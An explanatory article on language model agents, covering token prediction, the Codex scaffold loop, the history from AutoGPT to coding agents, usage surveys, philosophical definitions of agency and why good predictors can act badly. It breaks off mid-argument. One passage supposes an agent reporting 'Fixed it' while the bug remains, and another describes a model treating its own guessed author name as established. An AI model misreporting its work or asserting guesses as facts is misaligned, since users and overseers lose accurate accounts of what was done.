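# Are Language Model Agents Useful, and What Separates Predicting Text from Acting?

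## What is a language model agent, and what are people disagreeing about?

A language model agent is a computer program that combines a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with ordinary software that carries out the model's output as commands. While a chatbot's output is text for a person to read, an agent's output is used to edit files, run programs or fill in web forms, and the results return to the model as new text that shapes its next output. The best-known agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write computer code. Others do research on the web or operate a desktop computer through a virtual keyboard and mouse. People disagree about whether these programs are useful and, often in the same discussion, about whether "agent" is more than a commercial label for them.

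### How a language model produces text

Underneath every such product is a system that does one thing. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next small piece. These pieces are tokens, and a token is a word or a part of a word. In English most tokens are close to whole words, while other languages break up more finely: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. In symbols, the model computes

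P(next token | text so far)

where the upright bar means "given".

In the textbook's example, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, with almost nothing for "wasn't". To generate text, a program picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it picks "all" 44% of the time. This step is called sampling. The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "so long and thanks for all", the probabilities change to 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your". The chance of getting "all the" from the original text is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The numbers inside the model, which were set during training, stay fixed throughout.

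Predicting the next word is nearly enough to make a model answer questions, because questions on the web tend to be followed by answers. "Charles" is a probable continuation of "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", and "Darwin" is a probable continuation of that. But a likely continuation is not always helpful. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a user asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is quite plausible as the next line of a worksheet.

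Developers deal with this by training in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of existing text, which produces a base model. It then learns to imitate good examples by making the same kind of prediction on instructions paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

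### The loop around the model

After all this training, the model still only outputs tokens. Ordinary software called a scaffold turns some of those tokens into actions. It runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold that OpenAI uses for Codex. In an invented example of how it works, a programmer has written an online shop that fails one of its automatic tests, which are short pieces of code that compare the program's results with the correct ones. The programmer types "Fix the failing test".

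1. The scaffold assembles a text. It contains general instructions, a description of the available tools (one of them runs commands on the computer), the permissions in force, the name of the current folder and the programmer's sentence. The scaffold sends all of this to the model.
2. The model outputs tokens, and this time they spell out a tool call: run the tests.
3. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command and attaches the computer's reply to the end of the text. Eleven tests passed and one failed, because the total for a basket should have been 30 and came out as 10.
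4. From the longer text the model outputs another command, which prints the file that computes the total. The scaffold runs it and attaches the contents. The code adds up the prices and ignores the quantities.
5. The model outputs an edit that multiplies each price by its quantity, and the scaffold writes the change to the disk. The model's next command runs the tests again. The reply is that all twelve passed.
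6. The model outputs a message for the programmer that describes the change and contains no tool call. The scaffold displays the message and stops.

The model repeatedly computes probabilities for the next token. Conventional code, which a programmer could read line by line, does everything else. It assembles the text, samples each token, detects commands, runs them, adds the results to the text, and stops the process.

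In Bolin's description, the loop ends only when the model's output contains no further tool call, just a message to the user, which can be a question. This stopping rule doesn't depend on the test. If the model had output "Fixed it" straight after step 4, the loop would have ended there with the total still wrong.

The text also holds the memory of the run. Codex sends the whole history to the model again at every step, and each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and a run with hundreds of commands may fill it. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter substitute and continues from there.

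An agent is technically not very different from a chatbot. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the only difference is that the tokens an agent's model can generate include possible actions, and the principle is still token prediction. They illustrate this with ReAct, an early agent design in which the model's output alternates between written reasoning and commands. The task was to name another device that controls the program the Apple Remote was designed for. The model generated a search for that program, "Front Row", which found no page but returned a list of similar titles. It then generated a search for "Front Row (software)", which returned a page containing the answer, the keyboard's function keys. Readers will disagree about whether the system found a way around an obstacle or produced the line that usually comes next in that kind of text.

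### From AutoGPT to the coding agents

The loop is simple enough that hobbyists had it running within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. The two famous versions were AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Each prompted GPT-4 to turn a goal into a to-do list, then prompted it repeatedly to work through the list. Expectations were high. Fortune (2023) said BabyAGI could plan and carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or set up and run a content marketing business.

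Avram Piltch, who tried both programs for Tom's Hardware that April, could not find a practical use that they handled well. He asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an imaginary design firm, with a privacy policy stating that the firm collects no user data. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, AutoGPT had produced the pages, but the policy stated that the firm might collect names and addresses. On another job, AutoGPT's output described a test on a sample group of users, who did not exist, and ten seconds later described revisions "based on the feedback received". When asked to write five tutorials, BabyAGI kept rewriting its list and starting again at number one, and it would have gone on until the account ran out of credit.

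That judgment rests on one reviewer and a handful of sessions, but the wider public seems to have agreed. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) reports that most people had given up on both programs by the end of 2023, and attributes the failure to small early mistakes that led to larger ones. The same article says the change came in the second half of 2024, when products that could reliably finish programming jobs of many steps began to appear. By then, AI companies had moved a growing share of their training budgets into the stages after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning.

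Executives made large promises for 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, described agents handling paperwork and hotel bookings. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called agents "the new digital workforce" and forecast a multitrillion-dollar industry, as Fortune (2025) reported.

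A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, replied that none of it had happened. Newport's main example was ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product for general errands, which spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport did not deny that agents could program, but complained that nothing comparable had arrived for other kinds of work. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Newport that the underlying technology would never deliver, because companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools".

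Meanwhile, programming was changing fast. In autumn 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the industry was overpredicting and that "the Decade of the Agent" was a better name than the year of the agent. By February 2026 he was writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder called this a dramatic reversal. Karpathy is unusually well placed to judge, but this is one programmer's impression, and it concerns only code.

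Two surveys from 2026 show that coding agents had become a common working tool. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found lower numbers in April, when 37% of all respondents and 40% of developers used agents daily at work. The figure for all respondents was 14% in its 2025 survey. JetBrains' later dates and the choice of respondents may explain some of the difference between the two surveys, and JetBrains sells coding agents itself. Neither survey measured whether the work got better or cheaper, and heavy use doesn't necessarily mean that it did. Stack Overflow found that senior executives were more likely than developers to use agents daily, and it credits executive sponsorship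 with part of the spread, so some developers may be using agents because their superiors want them to.

### Two disputes

From AutoGPT through Newport to these surveys, the disagreement is about whether language model agents deliver value to the people and firms that use them. The strongest case in favour is that agents now finish work that someone would otherwise have had to pay a person to do, and that most professional programmers would hardly keep returning every week to a tool that gave them nothing. The best reply is that use and impressive demonstrations don't establish value, and that little may remain after subtracting the hours people spend instructing the agent, checking its output and fixing its mistakes, except in the few kinds of work where a computer can check the result.

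The dispute over agency is about what kind of thing the system is. Definitions of agency vary, but roughly, a system has agency if it acts for the sake of outcomes. Those who think language model agents have it can argue that a system that keeps changing its commands in response to results until a test passes is acting for an outcome in the only sense that anyone can check, whatever form its output takes. Those who disagree can argue that the model only supplies what a person would probably have written, and that no result is better or worse for the model. On this view, the ordinary code that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands gives its output consequences but doesn't give the model a goal.

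Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in an interview summarised in Web Directions' *Richard Sutton* that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they lack substantive goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects that such talk confuses levels of description, because at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a human is a predictor of the next piece of sense data.

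Whether a system is useful and whether it has agency are separate questions. A pocket calculator is useful, but nobody thinks it has agency. A mosquito that loses its host's scent, searches for it and finds it again has at least a little agency, though it isn't useful to anyone. Among language model products, a model that translates a letter in one pass, with no loop, can save its user an afternoon. BabyAGI, in 2023, ran by itself until the credit ran out and produced almost nothing of value. Whether it had any agency is still open to argument, because being useless doesn't rule agency in or out.

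People still have reasons to conflate agency with usefulness. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems which act on their own will be more intelligent and more economically valuable than systems which only inform human decisions. If that is right, agency tends to make systems more useful, but this is a claim about cause and effect and could turn out false. In everyday argument, some people say that a system can't do a job because it only predicts text, while others say that it must be more than a predictor because it did the job. Both inferences need a further premise about what the job requires, and usually neither side states it.

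Usefulness and agency mostly call for different evidence. For usefulness, the most informative studies measure uplift, the change in a person's or team's output caused by having the tool, ideally by giving it to some people at random and withholding it from others. Records of paid jobs that agents completed or failed are also evidence, as are employers' costs and revenues. None of this requires a view on what happens inside the model. For agency, the informative experiments test how a system responds when researchers block its usual route to a goal, change the goal but not the surroundings, or put it in a situation unlike anything in its training text. Others look inside the model for a representation of the result before the steps towards it appear. Doing well in all these experiments would not show that a system earns more than it costs.

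Tests of how long a task an agent can finish are relevant to usefulness to the extent that the tasks resemble work someone would pay for. They are also relevant to agency to the extent that finishing the tasks requires a change of approach that the model could not have copied from its training text.

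## What must a system have to count as an agent?

Most definitions of agency elaborate on one idea. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviewed eight of them and summarized an agent as "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment. People disagree about what "by itself" and "goals" require, so a thermostat qualifies under the loosest reading, while a language model fails the strictest however well it works.

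### A description that fits almost anything

One of the looser definitions, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, covers anything we can describe as taking in its surroundings through sensors and using effectors, such as limbs or motors, to act on them. A light with a motion sensor meets that standard. Computer scientists noticed early that such definitions were too broad. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) recounts that Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agent from a stronger one in 1995. The weak notion covers systems that run on their own, interact with other agents, respond to their surroundings and take initiative. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation.

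Reinforcement learning puts the loose picture into mathematics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give a general version. At each time step the system receives an observation and returns an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far, and a utility function u scores each moment between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the total score to expect from following it, with later scores counting for less:

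V = E[u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much less a score counts with each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a score ten steps away counts for about a third as much as a score now. An ideal agent follows the policy with the highest value.

A coding agent easily fits this description. It observes the computer's output and acts by issuing commands, and u might be 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. But a base model also fits, with the text so far as its observation and the next token as its action. In practice the designer picks u in advance, so nobody has to ask whether the system has a goal.

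Someone who encounters a finished system has to infer its goal from its behaviour, but behaviour alone never determines the goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point to the classical result that a utility function equal to zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. In less trivial cases, one can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has 20 degrees as its goal, or that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. Attributing goals therefore requires a further rule for deciding which attributions are meaningful.

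### Goals that explain behaviour

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system counts as an agent if the "intentional stance" is useful for predicting what it will do. Taking this stance means treating the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. The alternative is to predict from physics, which works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense. Describing it by its goal, "keep the room near 20 degrees", is about as simple as describing it by the rule it follows, "if it is too cold, start heating".

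Orseau and colleagues add a case that is closer to language models. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that plays at a high level even when it doesn't search through future moves. A mechanical description of the network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers used to turn a board position into a move, whereas "it wants to win" is a far shorter description. If the standard for agency is whether such a description is useful, showing that each output comes from a fixed calculation isn't enough to rule agency out.

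The same paper turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. An object moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the researchers compare two families of explanation. In the device family, each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the object. In the agent family, the object heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some errors. Each family starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

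P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, with odds of more than 200 million to one. An object that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, with odds of about 940 to one. Taking an inefficient route didn't matter much. One object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds in favour of an agent were still nearly 100,000 to one because the balloon was so hard to reach.

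The method's weakness is that its result depends on which explanations the researchers include. In another trial, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device family explained this path better when the researchers allowed only agents with a single fixed goal, but the same path became strong evidence for an agent when they allowed an occasional change of goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge.

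### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that such a method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

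Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and on the opposite side with a probability of 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Going right therefore leads to the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and going left with a probability of 0.30. An experimenter then changes the odds, so that the cheese is on the right with a probability of only 0.1. The two results swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the change goes left. In symbols, with D for the mouse's decision and q for the chance that the cheese is on the right,

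P(D = right | do(q = 0.9)) ≠ P(D = right | do(q = 0.1))

where do() marks an intervention, meaning that the experimenter sets q from outside instead of just observing it. A clockwork mouse that always ran right would find as much cheese as the real one before the change, but it would fail the test.

A change in behaviour isn't enough to make something an agent, though, since a steel rail expands in hot weather without any aim. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a control that cuts the link between the decision and its consequences. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, a mouse that was choosing to get the cheese should stop responding to where the cheese is, whereas the rail will still expand in the heat. Cutting the link between the mouse's position and whether it gets the cheese separates ends from means in a similar way. The mouse adapts to the ice only because its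 position affects whether it gets the cheese, so it should ignore the ice once that link is cut.

Under several assumptions, this procedure provably identifies the decisions in a system and what each decision is for. One assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change. Real systems don't, so a system that fails the test might still be an agent that responds poorly.

### A thermostat, a base model and a coding agent

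Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it follows a fixed rule that doesn't change when the heater does. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test.

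For a base model, training takes the place of the designers. Given the text "The room was cold, so she switched on the heater", the model assigns a high probability to continuations in which the room warms up. If someone connected the model's output to a real heater so that sentences about warmth made a real room colder, those probabilities would stay the same, because the numbers inside the model are fixed. Repeating the pretraining wouldn't change them either, because during pretraining the model's output affects neither the text it is trained to predict nor the temperature of any room. Pretraining would, however, produce a different model if developers changed how they score predictions. So pretraining passes the test if the outcome in question is the score, but not if it is something in the world.

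During a run, a base model's output may still change when the text describes a different world. If an earlier paragraph says that an electrician wired the heater backwards, the model may well write that a character switches it off to warm the room. But if the character is forgetful, the model would presumably have them switch it on again. The output depends on what a writer would probably put next, regardless of whether the room gets warmer.

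A coding agent has also been trained with reinforcement learning, and its training outcomes are real results, such as whether the tests passed. If passing them had required a different sequence of commands, training would have made that sequence more likely. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the training process as an agent. They say the policy it produces generally isn't one, because the policy no longer changes after training.

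The run is harder to classify. Suppose one company's computers are set up so that an edit has no effect until another command rebuilds the program. A coding agent makes the correct edit to the online shop and runs the tests, but the total is still wrong. It might keep repeating the edit, or it might run commands that reveal the missing rebuild and then rebuild after every edit. In the second case, its way of acting has changed because its actions had different effects. The numbers inside the model stay the same, and only the text that the scaffold sends back to it differs.

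Whether this is a new policy depends on how we define the policy. If it is a rule that maps the complete text to the next token, it hasn't changed, and the model fails the test. If it is a rule that maps the state of the files to the next command, it is new, and the model together with its scaffold and accumulated text passes. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when someone tells them about a change. But a rule that maps a person's complete life history to their next action might be fixed too, so critics who apply the first definition to a coding agent should explain why they don't apply it to people. They could answer that learning physically changes a brain but not a model's weights, but that adds a condition about mechanism to a test about behaviour. A later section covers experiments on how well agents adapt in unfamiliar surroundings.

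### Goals of its own

Enactivism, a stricter tradition, starts from how living things maintain themselves. On this basis, Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to meet three conditions.

Individuality means that a system draws the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A cell does this by producing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The argument is that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

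Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. On this account, an agent repeatedly changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment in a way that the environment typically does not. For example, a person who dives off a cliff uses their muscles, for a split second, to change their situation from standing on rock to falling. They then move through the air almost exactly like someone who fell, so statistics are not enough to define the asymmetry. It is also difficult to define in terms of energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it.

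Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Planets don't meet this condition, because they can't fail to follow the laws of nature. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body, but they aren't actions, because they follow no norm of the person's. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it builds and repairs itself, drives its own movement, and has to do something to go on existing. The definition doesn't exclude machines in principle.

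In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to language models, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as their main example, and conclude that the models lack autonomous agency. People build and maintain the model, and it is unclear whether "the system" is the text passing through, the model's fixed parameters or the hardware. Developers chose the measure of error used to train it, and nothing is at stake for it when it runs. It also does nothing until it receives a prompt, though Barandiaran and Almendros concede that an agent's loop and tools make the model partly a source of its own activity.

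Some philosophers would reject these conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that if a mind consists in the relations between inputs, internal states and outputs, language models comfortably count as agents. On that view, a person who reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella makes the same inference as a program that reads it and sends a message saying to take one, and it doesn't matter whether the program has a body. Enactivists answer that this view is too liberal because it would count any machine output as an action.

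One can also accept that agents need norms but deny that the norms must originate inside them. Most employees, for example, work towards goals that someone else set. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms of social origin, provided that the individual adopts them and is affected by success or failure. When a coding agent fails a test, the failure affects the rest of the run because the error message stays in the text, but it doesn't affect the model afterwards unless developers use the run for further training. Enactivists require more, since in their central cases failure threatens the system's existence. A program that had to earn the money for its own computing time, and stopped when the money ran out, would come closer to meeting this stricter condition, though it might write exactly the same code as before.

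One part of the enactivist case concerns performance, and it has become less convincing. Barandiaran and Almendros take a model's failure to register its mistakes unless prompted as a sign that it lacks norms. In a coding agent, a failing test provides that prompt, so no person need be involved. The same paper reports that newer reasoning models often have self-evaluation built in. These developments don't weaken the claim that nothing is at stake for the system, but neither would any improvement in what agents can do.

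Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner have these capacities only to a low degree, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some agency. Current AI agents have them to a higher degree. For now, people mostly set these systems' final goals, and the systems can only form sub-goals and carry out plans, whereas humans and other animals also revise their final goals. This account captures much of the difference that matters to enactivists without making it a requirement for agency.

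### Agency relative to a frame

Each of these definitions requires someone to decide where the system ends or what counts as a goal. Abel and colleagues argue that such decisions are unavoidable, because an observer judging whether a system has agency must first choose a boundary around it, a set of causal variables, a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. These choices make up a reference frame, and any verdict on agency is relative to it. For example, a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change. The coding agent's case depended on the same choice. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables the researcher includes.

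Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. An enactivist can object that a cell maintains its membrane whether or not anyone is watching, so at least one boundary doesn't depend on the observer. That seems right about the cell, but it is still a theorist's choice to treat the boundary a system maintains for itself as the one that matters for agency.

Even if the answer depends on the frame of reference, some answers are better than others. A passenger walking through a train has one measurable speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle go further, drawing on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines, rather than a property of individual systems. They also warn that calling a model an agent helps companies shift blame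 for its actions away from themselves, which is a good reason to be careful with the word in law and advertising. But what people call a coding agent doesn't affect whether it will try a different command after the first one fails.

Both sides of the dispute about language model agents should therefore state their frame first. Those who say "it only predicts the next token" usually draw the boundary around the model's fixed numbers. Those who say "it is trying to fix the program" usually include the scaffold and the text that builds up over a run. If the two sides agree about every command the system will output, they disagree only about words. If one side expects the system to find a way around an unfamiliar obstacle and the other expects it to repeat itself, they disagree about a fact, and an experiment can show who is right. The table separates these two kinds of disagreement for each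 definition.

| Definition | Thermostat | Base model | Coding agent | Disagreement about words | Disagreement about facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and effectors | Yes | Yes, if text counts as an environment | Yes | Whether such a broad term is worth having | None |
| Intentional stance, or the odds of agent against device | Borderline | Open | Plausibly yes, during a task | Which explanations to compare | Whether a goal predicts the output better than a rule without one |
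| Adaptation test | Not alone, but yes with its designers | Not the fixed model; pretraining adapts only to how developers score predictions | Not the fixed model; yes with its training; in the run, only if its way of acting changes | Whether the system includes its training or its accumulated text | Whether it adapts during a run to effects it never met in training |
| Enactive conditions | No | No | No, though it is partly the source of its activity | Whether agency requires self-maintenance | Whether failure has a lasting effect on the system |
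| Graded capacities | Very low | Low | Higher, with final goals mostly from people | Where on the scale to start saying "agent" | How much of each capacity the system has |

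## Why can a good predictor act badly?

A base model continues a text as its writer probably would, so it seems easy to get expert behaviour by training a model to predict records of experts at work and carrying out its predictions as actions. This often works, but it can fail even when every prediction about the experts is correct.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, demonstrates the problem with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many games, which include the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

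As a predictor, the model does as well as anyone could with that information. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right. With A for the box opened and O for what is in it,

P(O = prize | A = 1) = 1

Now the model plays instead of the expert. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, and suppose the random draw comes out as box 1. The text now contains the words "opened box 1", exactly as it did when the expert played, so the model again gives the prize a probability of 1. But the true chance is

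P(O = prize | do(A = 1)) = 1/2

where the intervention, do(), is now the model's own move.

The two numbers differ because the location of the prize influenced the expert's choice but not the model's. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

since the expert would never have opened box 1 if the prize had been in box 2. A random draw is equally likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize is, so the 1 and the 0 both become 1/2, and the answer stays at 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. The remedy is to leave the probability of one's own action out of the calculation and keep only the probability of what happened afterwards. A player can learn something from finding a frog, but not from having picked the box.

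This remedy requires knowing what causes what, which the records don't show. Suppose a magician secretly moved the prize into whichever box the player opened. Opening box 1 would then put the prize there, so P(O = prize | do(A = 1)) would be 1. The records of this game would look exactly like the expert's, with each box opened half the time and a prize every time, so collecting more records wouldn't help tell the two games apart.

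In a single round, the delusion only produces a false forecast, because no player without inside information could choose better. Over many rounds, it also leads to worse choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model must imitate this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best. When the calculation treated the model's past pulls as ordinary evidence, two of three runs settled on a wrong arm. One of them pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds, although only five rounds paid out. When the calculation treated past pulls as interventions, all three runs tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

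Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the result. Each arm starts with a probability of 0.2 of being the best. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If its own pull counts as evidence, the new probability for arm 3 is

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

so losing has made arm 3 look better. Without the 0.6 and the 0.1, which describe how an expert chooses, the probability falls to 0.08.

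### Guesses that become facts

People who write text usually know things that they don't write down. A language model trained to predict their text can therefore treat its own guesses as if they came from someone who knew the answer. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem auto-suggestive delusion. In one of its examples, a user asks about a research paper, and the model, which has no information about who wrote it, guesses the name "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so once the name is in the text, the model's later output treats Maxwell's authorship as established.

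How much harm this does depends on what the agent observes after it acts. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations reveal the hidden information. For example, if a coding agent's training records came from programmers who already knew which file contained the bug, its model may overestimate the probability that a file the agent opened at random contains the bug. But the scaffold then adds the file's contents to the text, and if the code is plainly fine, that should correct the estimate. A chatbot that guesses an author's name gets no such correction unless the user objects.

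Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy by training the model further on the results of its own actions. In their game, a player opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches until they match a secret code. Ten digits of the code never change, and the other five are random in each game. A small model first learned from records of players who knew the whole code and never needed a second attempt. It could learn the ten fixed digits but had to guess the rest, and after guessing it overestimated the probability that the padlock was open. The researchers then let it play and trained it on these games, with its failures labelled. The gap between its forecasts and the true probabilities, on their measure, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the retraining mainly corrected the forecasts. The expert records were still valuable, because a model that learned only from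 random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

### Choosing as if someone else will finish the job

A related flaw, which the same paper calls predictor-policy incoherence, concerns the actor's future choices. In one example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so picking them is the best strategy. Any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

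Suppose a model learns from people who pick at random. To make it play well, its users ask for the moves that a winner would have made, by putting a label for "win" at the start of the text. Only a quarter of the random players who start with a diamond go on to pick two more, so

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. This correctly predicts how the winners in the records started, but it is a bad way to choose. If the model started with a diamond, it would always pick two more, because every recorded winner who started that way did so. A heart is the better opening only for players who might not follow through. In the same way, a coding agent's model might avoid a thorough rewrite of a program because most people who began one gave up.

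Training on the model's own winning games fixes this step by step. When the model plays, a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time. The probability of starting with a diamond therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one round of retraining, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy in finite games that end in a win or a loss, if the model starts with some chance of taking every action. They also trained a small model on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and retrained it twice on games it had played against a random opponent. Its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. These are toy experiments, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-size language models to later work. But the card example doesn't depend on model size, since even a perfect predictor of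 those players would start with a diamond with probability 1/3.

### One slip leads to another

Real predictors also make mistakes, and a mistake changes the situation the model has to act in next. If an expert driver always stays in the middle of the road, recordings of that driver don't show how to get back from the edge.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a learner makes a wrong choice with probability e in the kinds of situations that the expert encountered, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as eT². In the worst case, one slip takes the learner somewhere the recordings never went, and every remaining step goes wrong. Adding up the damage from a slip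 at each possible step gives about

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ eT²/2

With e = 0.001, a run of 100 steps has about 5 bad ones, and a run of 200 has about 20. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Their remedy is a procedure called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert says what they would have done at each point, and the researchers add those answers to the training data and train again. The extra cost then grows as ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can steer back from the verge within a few steps, u is small, and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. For a coding agent, u is small for most wrong edits because another edit can reverse them, but it is large for a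 command that deletes the only copy of a database.

More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain imitation, using recordings alone, can keep total error growing only in proportion to T. The result holds when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner uses a single rule for all steps and can represent the expert's rule. It also requires training with the logarithmic loss, which language models use in pretraining. Added up over a sequence, this loss measures how well the model predicts the whole sequence. For experts whose choices vary, as human writers' choices do, the worst case is still quadratic. Error can therefore grow as eT², but it doesn't for every imitator.

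Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner predicts the expert more accurately, but self-delusion remains however accurate the learner is and however much data it has. Expert answers about the learner's own situations do cure self-delusion, because the training data then includes moves the learner made without knowing what the expert knew. Recordings can't supply those answers, because once the learner makes a different move from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

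### Is every long answer doomed?

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, made a starker argument. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

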